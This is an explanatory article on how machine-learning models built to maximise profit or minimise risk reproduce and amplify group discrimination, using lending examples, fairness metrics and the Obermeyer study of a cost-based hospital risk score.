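# How AI systems built to maximise profit or minimise risk can amplify discrimination

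## How a profit or risk target becomes a decision about people

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to help decide whom to lend to, hire, treat or investigate. Most of these models come from machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases. The organisation usually wants to maximise or minimise some quantity, such as profit, cost or expected loss (the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability). This quantity, called the system's objective, normally includes no measure of how decisions differ between protected groups, which are groups of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination.

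Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, list uses of algorithms from loan default and money laundering to diabetes screening, kidney transplants, building inspections and child protection. They warn that such algorithms can entrench existing inequities and make them worse. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, lists five ways algorithms can discriminate unintentionally, taken from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst: the choice of what to predict, the labelling of past examples, the collection of those examples, the choice of input features, and proxies. Each is part of how an objective becomes a decision.

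### From past records to an action

A bank that makes small loans, for example, starts with records of earlier borrowers' income, debts, payment history, and whether they repaid. The records show outcomes only for people who got a loan, so the bank cannot check whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Somebody at the bank then chooses a target, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. The choice looks easy for a bank, since defaults cost it money, but it is much harder in hiring. Zuiderveen Borgesius asks whether a "good" employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. If poorer staff live further out and depend on bad transport, and people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, then a model that predicts punctuality will give people with an immigrant background lower scores, even where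 they outperform colleagues at everything else. Hospitals faced the same problem when they used a patient's predicted cost as a measure of medical need.

Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the past records as closely as possible, usually on average over everybody. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on algorithmic bias notes that when one group supplies most of the records, a procedure that weighs all errors equally may reduce errors for the majority by allowing more for the minority.

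The trained model gives each new applicant a score, in this case an estimated probability of default. The bank compares the score with a cut-off to decide whether to lend. An employer with ten interview slots would instead rank applicants by score and invite the top ten. Sometimes a member of staff makes the final decision, but Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that people often lack the time or context to do more than accept a computer's recommendation, and may follow it to limit their own responsibility.

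### The cut-off that maximises profit

In the bank's case, the objective enters at the cut-off. Suppose a loan earns the bank 200 if the borrower repays and loses it 800 if the borrower defaults. Write *p* for the probability of default. The expected profit on the loan is

200 × (1 − *p*) − 800 × *p* = 200 − 1,000 × *p*

which is above zero whenever *p* is below 200/(200 + 800), or 20%. An applicant with a 10% risk brings in 100 on average, and an applicant with a 30% risk loses the bank 100. With any other gain and loss, the cut-off is the gain divided by the sum of the two.

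The same rule appears in several forms in the research literature. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the bank's profit on a repaid loan is the interest and its loss on a default is the whole sum lent, so a loan of 800 at 25% gives the figures above. The rule then depends only on the interest rate, not on the size of the loan. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) sets the gain at 1 − *c* and the loss at *c*, so the bank lends when the probability of repayment exceeds *c*. Setting *c* at 0.8 gives the 20% rule.

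Lenders set strict cut-offs because a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when the borrower repays, as *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) explains. At 5% interest, a bank would expect to lose money on any borrower whose risk of default is above about 4.8%.

This rule does not mention race or sex, and every applicant with a 19% risk gets the loan. According to *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019), an unregulated bank maximises revenue by lending exactly when the probability of repayment exceeds the break-even point, so it could not earn more by departing from the rule. A regulator can change which policy is best for the bank by adding a fairness constraint, a limit on group differences that the bank must respect while it pursues profit. There is also a moral case for the rule. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) defends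 a single cut-off because it holds everyone to the same standard.

That defence depends heavily on the score. The derivation treats *p* as known, but in practice the bank has an estimate from old records. It also assumes that the bank can fund every profitable loan and pays nothing to review an application. A rule that doesn't mention groups can still depend on group membership through the estimate. In *Protecting the Protected Group*, the break-even point depends only on the applicant's features other than group membership, while the probability of repayment depends on both those features and the group.

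### Why leaving out race or sex does not equalise outcomes

Deleting race and sex from the data does not bring equal results, and an invented example shows why. Two groups of 1,000 people apply to the bank, and the model accurately sorts them into three levels of risk.

| Default risk | Average profit per loan | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +150 | 500 | 200 |
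| 15% | +50 | 300 | 300 |
| 40% | −200 | 200 | 500 |

With the cut-off at 20%, the bank lends to 800 people in group A and 500 in group B. This can happen even if the model has no data on group membership, because the groups differ in income, savings and past debts, all of which the model uses. Some of those differences may result from discrimination by employers or landlords, but the bank's records don't show what caused them.

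A second problem comes from proxies, which are recorded features that stand in for something else, such as a postcode that reveals race in a segregated city. If members of group B defaulted more often in the past and mostly live in certain districts, the postcode helps to predict default, and training will give it weight whether or not living there affects repayment. A careful applicant from one of those districts then gets a worse score because of their neighbours' defaults. Deleting the postcode may not help much if shopping habits, schools and first names together carry the same information. The word "proxy" also covers a target that stands in for what the organisation cares about, as cost did for medical need.

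Deleting the trait can even make scores less accurate for the people the deletion is meant to protect. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained diabetes models on a US health survey of about 18,000 adults and assumed that patients benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. The model without race and ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. It gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that risk score had diabetes. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening they could expect to benefit from.

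Adding race to the model corrected its risk scores, but patients of different races still qualified at different rates. With the same 1.5% cut-off for everyone, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients qualified. These rates reflected real differences in risk, and the group with more disease got more of the help. A gap in outcomes therefore cannot show by itself whether a system treats anyone badly, so researchers use several measures together.

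### Measuring a difference between groups

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives a given decision. In the invented example, the selection rate for loans is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were correct.

Error rates by group show how the bank's mistakes affect each group. If the scores are right, 850 people in group A would repay a loan, and the bank refuses 120 of them, or 14%. In group B, 745 people would repay, and the bank refuses 300, or 40%. The bank is therefore nearly three times as likely to refuse a reliable borrower in group B as one in group A. It also lends to 47% of the people in group A who will default, but to only 22% of those in group B. Papers often call these two errors false positives and false negatives, but which is which depends on whether the writer counts default or repayment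 as the "positive" outcome, so it helps to check who is harmed by each error.

Scores are calibrated when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. Unlike the race-blind diabetes scores, the invented bank's scores are calibrated, because 15% of applicants with a score of 15% default in both group A and group B.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that calibrated scores cannot, in general, also produce equal errors across groups. Let *b* be the share of a group that defaults, *y* the average score of its defaulters and *x* the average score of its repayers. If the scores are calibrated, those in each group add up to the number of defaulters in it, so *b* × *y* + (1 − *b*) × *x* = *b*. Errors are equal, in this sense, when *x* and *y* are the same for both groups. If the groups have different values of *b*, the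 equation can then hold for both only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means that the model predicts every case perfectly. No real model does this, so when groups default at different rates, a lender has to give up either calibration or equal errors, and a critic can nearly always find a measure on which the system fails.

US employment practice uses the four-fifths rule, set out in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, that generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The bank's ratio is 50/80, or 62.5%, so the same rates in hiring would generally count as such evidence. The 80% threshold is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically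 and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few applicants.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law sorts discrimination claims into two theories. The National Law Review, a legal news site, sets them out for Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination. One of these, disparate treatment, means treating a person less favourably because of a protected trait. The claimant must prove intent, and can do so with direct or indirect evidence, including data.

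Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. A claimant can win such a case without proving intent.

An employer commits disparate treatment if its model subtracts points for being a woman. It risks disparate impact if its model ranks applicants by predicted punctuality and so screens out people who live far from the centre. The EEOC guidelines let an employer defend a selection procedure that has an adverse impact by validating it, which means showing evidence that it relates to job performance. They also tell employers to look for a less discriminatory alternative. If two procedures serve the purpose about equally well, the employer should use the one with the smaller adverse impact.

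The federal government has turned against this framework. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concluded that the EEOC's guidelines and interpretations are unconstitutional. The department objects that they made employers liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent, and so pushed employers to discriminate by race to even out the numbers. The statute has not changed. HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026) advises employers that disparate-impact liability survives under Title VII and under state and local law, although federal enforcement priorities may shift. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency sent its plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. Before any final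 rule had appeared, the National Law Review reported that the official agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Researchers can still use the four-fifths comparison to describe a gap, with or without the guidelines.

### Reproduction and amplification

A system reproduces discrimination when its decisions repeat a group difference in the data at about the same size. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications and trained it on admissions files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors apparently had.

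Amplification means that the difference between groups is larger in a system's output than in its input, which can happen within one decision. In the invented example, 85% of group A and 74.5% of group B would repay, a gap of 10.5 percentage points, but the approval rates are 30 points apart. Because of the cut-off, a modest difference in risk leads the bank to approve most of group A and reject half of group B, even though it has made no arithmetic error and has no dislike of group B.

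Amplification can also build up over time, when decisions change the data used for later ones. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average level of crime. They record more crime there because they are looking harder. If the department then sends patrols wherever recorded crime is highest, the next year's figures will overstate the neighbourhood's share of crime even more.

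In the mathematical model of *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), when a lender follows its best unconstrained policy for each group, the average can rise for groups that start above a certain level and fall for those that start below it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* finds that profit-maximising lending does not lower a group's average score if every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected credit score. The gap between groups can still widen, since the group with more approvals may gain more. The results depend heavily on how each model assumes a default affects the borrower.

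Both terms use the recorded data as the baseline, which is a weakness. If police records overstate crime in one district, a system that merely reproduces them is still wrong about the people who live there.

### Prejudice and statistical discrimination

Economists distinguished two motives for discrimination long before machine learning. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker analysed prejudice as a taste, meaning that some employers dislike dealing with a group and will give up money to avoid it. Suppose the manager of the invented bank dislikes group B and lends to its members only if their default risk is below 10%, while keeping the limit at 20% for everyone else. The bank then refuses the 300 people in group B with a 15% risk and forgoes an average profit of 50 on each, or 15,000 in all. A rival who cared only about profit would lend to them.

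Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) described how discrimination can be profitable. In statistical discrimination, a decision maker who cannot observe an individual's relevant traits relies on the average for that person's group. Suppose the bank has no scores and knows only which group each applicant belongs to. The average default risk is 15% in group A and 25.5% in group B, so an average loan earns 50 in group A and loses 55 in group B. The bank makes the most profit by lending to everybody in group A and nobody in group B, although half of group B would have been profitable customers. Partial information weakens this effect but does not remove it. In Phelps's account, an employer with an unreliable test combines each applicant's result with the group average, and gives the average more weight the less reliable the test is. Arrow added that employers' beliefs about a group can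 be self-fulfilling, because people who expect no reward for training have less reason to train.

A system that maximises profit has no dislike of any group, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* concludes that applying a single, well-chosen cut-off to accurate risk estimates rules out taste-based discrimination. The system can still discriminate statistically, by judging people on group averages. Anything that helps predict default raises profit, so training will pick up these averages from any proxies for group membership in the data, even if nobody asked for it. Better data on individuals reduce the need for group averages, which is one reason a good model can treat people more fairly than a loan officer relying on a hunch.

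A model can learn old prejudice from the outcome it is trained to predict. A bank model trained on whether borrowers repaid predicts borrowers' behaviour. But if the bank trains it on which applicants loan officers approved in the past, as the medical school did with its admissions files, the model will imitate the officers, including any who turned away good customers out of prejudice.

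## Why cut-offs and rankings enlarge small group differences

Suppose 60% of the people in group A succeeded in a job and 40% of those in group B did, and a model can infer nothing about new applicants except their group. Its best estimate of an applicant's chance of success is then 60% in group A and 40% in group B. If the employer must either accept or reject each applicant, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, it should accept anyone more likely to succeed than fail. It therefore accepts all of group A and none of group B. A gap of 20 percentage points in past success rates becomes a gap of 100 points in acceptance rates.

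No other rule gets more decisions right than accepting everyone in group A and no one in group B, which gives the right decision for 60% of the people in each group. If the employer kept the original gap by accepting a random 60% of group A and a random 40% of group B, only 52% of its decisions would be right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a company used to hire 51% of its male applicants and 49% of its female applicants. A system that predicts each applicant's chance of being hired, and hires those above 50%, hires every man and no woman. Plecko and Bareinboim attribute 2 percentage points of the resulting 100-point gap to past outcomes and 98 to the cut-off. In the 60/40 example, the split is 20 and 80. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and the 80 points come from rounding 0.6 up to 1 and 0.4 down to 0.

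Real models use more information about people than their group alone, which weakens the effect. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) proves that when scores are calibrated, picking the most likely answer distorts the totals most if the data carry no information about individuals, and not at all if the model predicts perfectly. In between, the distortion cannot exceed the average probability that the model gave to wrong answers. For group A above, the distortion is 40 points and that average is 48.

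They also measured the effect in a commercial file of American voters, whose vendor estimates the probability that each voter belongs to each racial group and then records the most likely one. Every voter with a 55% chance of being white and a 40% chance of being Black is recorded as white. In North Carolina, where voters state their own race, the file had 28.2% fewer African-American voters than had identified themselves as such. Badly calibrated probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of the shortfall, and picking the most likely label accounted for the other 11.9.

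### Selecting from the top

Many organisations have a fixed number of places and take the highest scores. Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, and group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. The curves overlap almost completely. The selection rates depend on where the organisation puts the cut-off:

| Share of group A selected | Share of group B selected | Ratio of B to A |
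|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| 3% | 1.9% | 0.62 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.58 |

With the same model and the same applicants, an employer that selects half of group A passes the four-fifths rule, but one that selects 3% fails it. The ratio of the other group's selection rate to group A's drops below 0.8 once the employer selects less than about 36% of group A. An employer could go from passing to failing just by advertising more widely and getting more applicants per job.

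The ratio falls because bell curves thin out quickly. At a score *x* standard deviations above group A's average, group B's curve is e^(−0.2*x* − 0.02) times as high as group A's. This factor is 0.98 at the average, 0.67 at the cut-off for the top 3%, and 0.54 at three standard deviations above the average.

Whether a strict cut-off enlarges the difference depends on the measure. The gap in percentage points shrinks from 8 at the middle cut-off to 1 at the 3% cut-off. The ratio seems the better guide when places are scarce, because it compares one applicant's chances with another's. At lenient cut-offs, the disparity appears in the rejection rates. In the top row of the table, the employer rejects 10% of group A and 14% of group B.

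The result also depends on both groups' scores being equally spread. If group B's scores had a standard deviation 1.2 times as large as group A's, with the same lower average, the strict cut-off would select about 4.1% of group B against 3% of group A. An auditor therefore needs to look at the whole distribution, because the averages alone don't show which group will be underrepresented above a strict cut-off.

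The same arithmetic applies when selection is a harm. In the surveillance model of Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, a system checks 1,000 indicators, an innocent person matches each with a probability of 0.5%, and the system flags anyone with 15 or more matches. The average innocent person has five, and about 226 innocent people in a million get flagged. Now suppose the authorities watch another group more closely, so that its innocent members average six matches. About 1,400 in a million of them get flagged, roughly six times as many, though their exposure is only a fifth higher. At a threshold of ten matches the ratio would be about 2.6. Making the rule stricter reduces the number of false alerts in both groups but leaves the remaining ones more concentrated in the group under closer watch. (This assumes that the matches are independent, which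 real movements and purchases are not.)

Rankings can enlarge small group differences even without a cut-off, because people pay most attention to the top of a list. In a job-search example from *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018), women's average relevance to the employer is only 0.03 lower than men's on a 0-to-1 scale, but ranking applicants by relevance gives the women 30% less exposure, by the paper's calculation. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) notes that a ranking has to put even tied candidates in some order, so tiny or non-existent differences become distinct positions.

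### How researchers measure amplification

Much of the research on measuring this effect began with pictures. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label who is doing what in photographs. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's labels. Across 212 activities, the skew towards one gender grew by 5 percentage points on average, and by 7.2 points for activities already strongly skewed. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. When the model was unsure about a cook, it may have guessed the more common gender, much as the employer bets on group A.

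*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found faults in that measure. A second image collection had about two and a half times as many men as women, but men appeared in only 56% of the pictures with ovens, so pictures of women were more likely to include an oven. The measure still treated ovens as a male object because men appeared in most of the oven pictures. It also did not distinguish between a model guessing the object from the person's gender and guessing the gender from the object.

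Their replacement separates the two directions. To measure how group influences decisions, it subtracts each group's true rate from its predicted rate, counts the change as positive if it strengthens the existing association, and averages the results. In the 60/40 example, both groups' rates move 40 points in the direction that widens the existing gap, so the measure is 0.4. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for pupils learning English, uses a simpler definition. It subtracts the gap in the data from the gap in the predictions, which gives 0.8 for the same decisions. Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

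Wang and Russakovsky also showed how much measured amplification depends on the cut-off. The earlier model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved its cut-off so that the totals matched, amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction that Zhao and colleagues had designed to reduce amplification only lowered it to 0.021.

How a model is trained also affects how much it amplifies bias. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created artificial groups by inverting some images, which let them control how strongly group and label were associated. Models did not amplify bias when group and label were unrelated. Amplification generally increased with the strength of the association, until the association was nearly perfect. It was higher in very small and very large models than in medium-sized ones,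 lower with very small or very large training sets, and highest early in training.

The most useful experiment blended two pictures, one showing the group and one showing the thing to be classified. The model exaggerated the association between the two when the group was easier to recognise, and dampened it when the group was harder to recognise. This is worrying for hiring, where a first name or a postcode may be much easier for a model to pick up than ability. But the experiments covered only two-way image classification with two artificial groups, so the results may not carry over unchanged to job applications.

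*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares the gap in prediction error between two groups under one shared model with the gap when each group has its own model. In its equations for simple linear models, sharing a model can widen the gap even if the groups are the same size. Stopping training early or penalising large weights can prevent this, but using a bigger model may not. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) looks for bias amplification in a medical language model by comparing the words it predicts for each group of patients with how often those words appear in clinical notes about that group.

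Most of these measures share the weakness noted earlier, that their baseline is the recorded data. The usual example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in its predictions at nearly every cut-off, but they found a large racial gap in how often it wrongly labelled people high-risk at every realistic cut-off. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports amplification in a new model trained on the COMPAS data. The rate of favourable outcomes for the disadvantaged group was 48% of the other group's in the data and 37% in the model's predictions. The findings are compatible because they concern different models and measures, but the claim that "COMPAS amplifies bias" is too vague to be judged true or false unless it specifies which model and measure it refers to.

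### Calibrated scores with unequal errors

A developer who sets no fairness constraint still ends up favouring one notion of fairness. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that training a model only to reduce its average error tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group.

Their bound depends on the excess loss, which is how much the model's average squared error exceeds that of the best possible score based on all the features and group membership. The average calibration error is at most four times the square root of the excess loss. If the excess is 0.0001, scores are off by no more than 0.04 on average. The guarantee is weaker for small groups. With the same excess, the limit is about 0.03 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.2 for one that makes up 1%, which is too loose to guarantee much.

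As the previous section explained, calibrated scores from an imperfect model cannot also produce equal errors when success rates differ between groups. Liu and colleagues put a lower limit on the gap in average scores between people with the same outcome in different groups. When the model is close to the best possible score, this gap is at least about *C* × *Q*. *Q* is the average distance between the groups' success rates and the overall rate, and *C* is the share of the variation in outcomes that nobody could predict from the data. In the 60/40 example with groups of equal size, *Q* is 0.1 and *C* is 0.96, so the gap is at least 0.096. The actual gap is exactly 0.096, since people who succeed have a score of 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, against an average of 0.52 for everyone who succeeds.

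Training on more data does not necessarily close the gap in scores between groups among people with the same outcome. Liu and colleagues trained models on records of 48,842 people to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. More training examples reduced the calibration error but not this gap. Scores stayed close to calibrated for race and gender even when the model could not use either. Moving a single cut-off does not solve the problem in general either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation of two groups with calibrated scores and success rates of 50% and 30%, in which the groups' error rates differed at every cut-off.

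The result assumes a flexible enough model, enough training data, and features that roughly predict group membership. The race-blind diabetes model described earlier was miscalibrated because its inputs did not capture the differences in risk between racial groups. Calibration is also a weak requirement, since a model can meet it by giving everyone their group's average or by accurately predicting a badly chosen target. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an adequate test of fairness only where one would already expect unconstrained training with enough data to be fair.

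Calibration can also be lost when a cut-off turns scores into decisions. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) built approximately calibrated scores from the COMPAS data and flagged everyone who scored above one half. Among the people it did not flag, 32.7% of white defendants and 36.2% of Black defendants reoffended, so not being flagged indicated a different risk of reoffending for each group.

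### When the gap does not grow

A cut-off can also shrink a gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) points out that if both groups' scores are well above the cut-off, everyone gets the same decision. The hypothetical bank in the previous section approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B because its 20% limit on default risk falls between its customers' risk levels. If it earned as much on a repaid loan as it lost on a default, the limit would be 50%, so it would lend to everyone and the gap would disappear.

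The gap also stays the same, on average, if an organisation allots places by lottery, with each person's chance equal to their score. The bank would then approve 85% of group A and 74.5% of group B, the same shares that would repay. But it would also make 420 loans to people with a 40% risk of default and lose an average of 200 on each. Its expected profit would fall from 135,000 to 41,250, so a bank that maximises profit will not choose a lottery.

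The loss of accuracy is smaller in other settings. When Dong and colleagues labelled North Carolina's voters at random in proportion to the probabilities, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 77.6%. When they instead chose all the labels together so that the totals matched the probabilities, accuracy was 84.1%. This second method loses little accuracy because voters' probabilities vary, so it can change the labels of the most doubtful cases. It could not help the employer in the 60/40 example, who cannot tell one member of a group from another.

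*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends lotteries on moral grounds, drawing on the philosopher John Broome. If several people have a claim to something that only one can have, a lottery respects the losers' claims by giving them a chance. The paper also notes that decision makers who always pick the same candidates never learn how the others would have done. A weighted lottery prevents any distortion in the scores from being amplified, but does not remove it.

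Plecko and Bareinboim would make the choice a legal one. American law lets an employer justify some group differences by business necessity, and they propose two versions of that defence. The weak version would excuse only the difference that already exists in real outcomes, and the strong version would also excuse whatever the cut-off adds. In the 60/40 example, the weak version would excuse 20 points of the employer's 100-point gap, and the strong version would excuse all of it.

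## Choosing high-risk patients by predicted cost

A well-calibrated score can still direct help to the wrong people if its target is a poor substitute for what matters. American hospitals had this problem with a commercial score used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) traced a racial disparity in the score to the choice of target. The researchers had the score's inputs, target and predictions for patients at one large academic hospital, along with their medical records. Outside researchers seldom see all of this for a commercial product, so they usually have to guess why a disparity arises.

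The hospital used the score for a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Such programmes are expensive, so health systems rely on software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year. The paper does not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum sells to hospitals.

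The study compared 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all of whom had insurance. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor received background information and was asked to consider enrolling them.

### Equal costs and unequal illness

The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs in the following year. The claims show the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The software does not use race. The hospital treats high predicted costs as a sign of great medical need, and great need as a sign that the patient would benefit from the programme.

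Using cost to measure need underestimates the needs of Black patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than White patients' care. The gap was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

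The study could not determine why less money was spent on Black patients. Poverty can make it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even for people with insurance. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. The paper cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care.

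A model that predicts costs accurately will, on average, rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient. Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol than White patients with the same scores. Based on earlier studies, the difference in a standard measure of blood sugar would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates.

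Comparing the score with actual costs, which it was trained to predict, did not reveal any of this. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore close to calibrated by race for cost, as expected from Liu and colleagues' result on unconstrained training.

Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the bias either, because it ignores how sick patients are. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients qualified automatically. The four-fifths rule would therefore have shown no sign of a disadvantage to Black patients. Yet they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients.

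Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the size of the bias. They replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and stopped when patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably raise the share by less, because it would have to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used their actual illnesses.

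The score reproduced a difference in spending that was already in the data. The programme could then widen the difference in care, because it gave extra help to some healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients who had already received less care.

### Retraining the model on other targets

If the target causes the bias, changing the target should change who gets selected. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models the same way on two-thirds of their data, leaving out race. One predicted total costs, one predicted "avoidable" costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table shows what share of all costs and illnesses in the remaining third of the data the patients with the top 3% of scores accounted for.

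| Target | Total costs captured | Avoidable costs captured | Active chronic conditions captured | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, so a developer could have defended any of them as accurate. Yet the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high with the illness target as with the cost target. (The 14.1% is lower than the commercial score's 17.7% because it comes from a different cost model, trained on this hospital's patients and not on a national sample.)

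The three models had the same kinds of input and the same training procedure, so the difference in their results is strong evidence that the choice of target matters. The results also show that developers learn little from overall accuracy, because a developer who compared the models only on how well they predicted total costs would have picked the one that selected the fewest Black patients.

### What doctors did with the score

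Doctors had more information than the score and could have corrected it, but in practice they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled in the programme. To simulate doctors who relied only on the score, Obermeyer and colleagues drew patients at random within each percentile at the actual enrolment rate, which gave a Black share of 18.3%. They describe the difference as a small correction by doctors, but it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.83).

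If the programme had instead taken the patients with the most predicted illness within each percentile, 26.9% of those chosen would have been Black. Dropping the commercial score and ranking everyone by predicted illness would have made the share 29.2%.

The people who enrolled accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% under the random draw. Ranking patients by predicted illness within each percentile would have raised the share to 6.4%. On this measure, the doctors chose patients who were no sicker than those a random draw would have picked. The comparison may be unfair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on factors the simulations left out, such as which clinic a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. But a hospital cannot assume that a doctor's final decision makes a biased score harmless.

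### The case for predicting cost

Developers had reasons to choose cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might seem to offer the most savings. The hospital's contracts with insurers gave it a direct interest in those savings. According to the Star Tribune, hospitals had started using programs like Impact Pro to manage contracts under which they bore some of the financial risk of their patients' care. Costs are also easier to measure than health, because insurance claims record them, while health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure.

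The manufacturer's approach was common. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar models, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

The argument from savings is weaker than it looks, however. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management programmes do not reduce costs across the board. They work mainly by preventing medical crises that lead to very expensive treatment, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for patients whose costs it can prevent. The model trained on avoidable costs did this better than the one trained on total costs, capturing 21.5% of avoidable costs instead of 18.7%, and it also selected more Black patients. Even the illness model captured nearly as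 much avoidable cost as the total-cost model. If emergency visits and hospital stays are a fair measure of what the programme can prevent, predicting total cost was a poor choice even for a hospital that cared only about money. (Tax authorities have a similar choice to make about what an audit model should predict.)

The difficulty of measuring need is a better argument, and it applies to the illness target too. A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of diabetes. A model trained on whether a doctor has ever told people they have the disease could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care. Training on blood tests given to everyone in a survey would largely avoid this.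 If Black patients at the hospital had more undiagnosed illness, the study understated the bias, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate their need.

All these models also rely on the assumption that the sickest patients gain the most from the programme, which may be wrong for people whose conditions are too advanced or already under control. To test this assumption, a hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme.

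In its defence, UnitedHealth Group told the Star Tribune that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, which is supported by the nearly equal costs of Black and white patients with the same score. But hospitals used the predictions to decide who needed care, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs.

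### Spending gaps and cost models in other data

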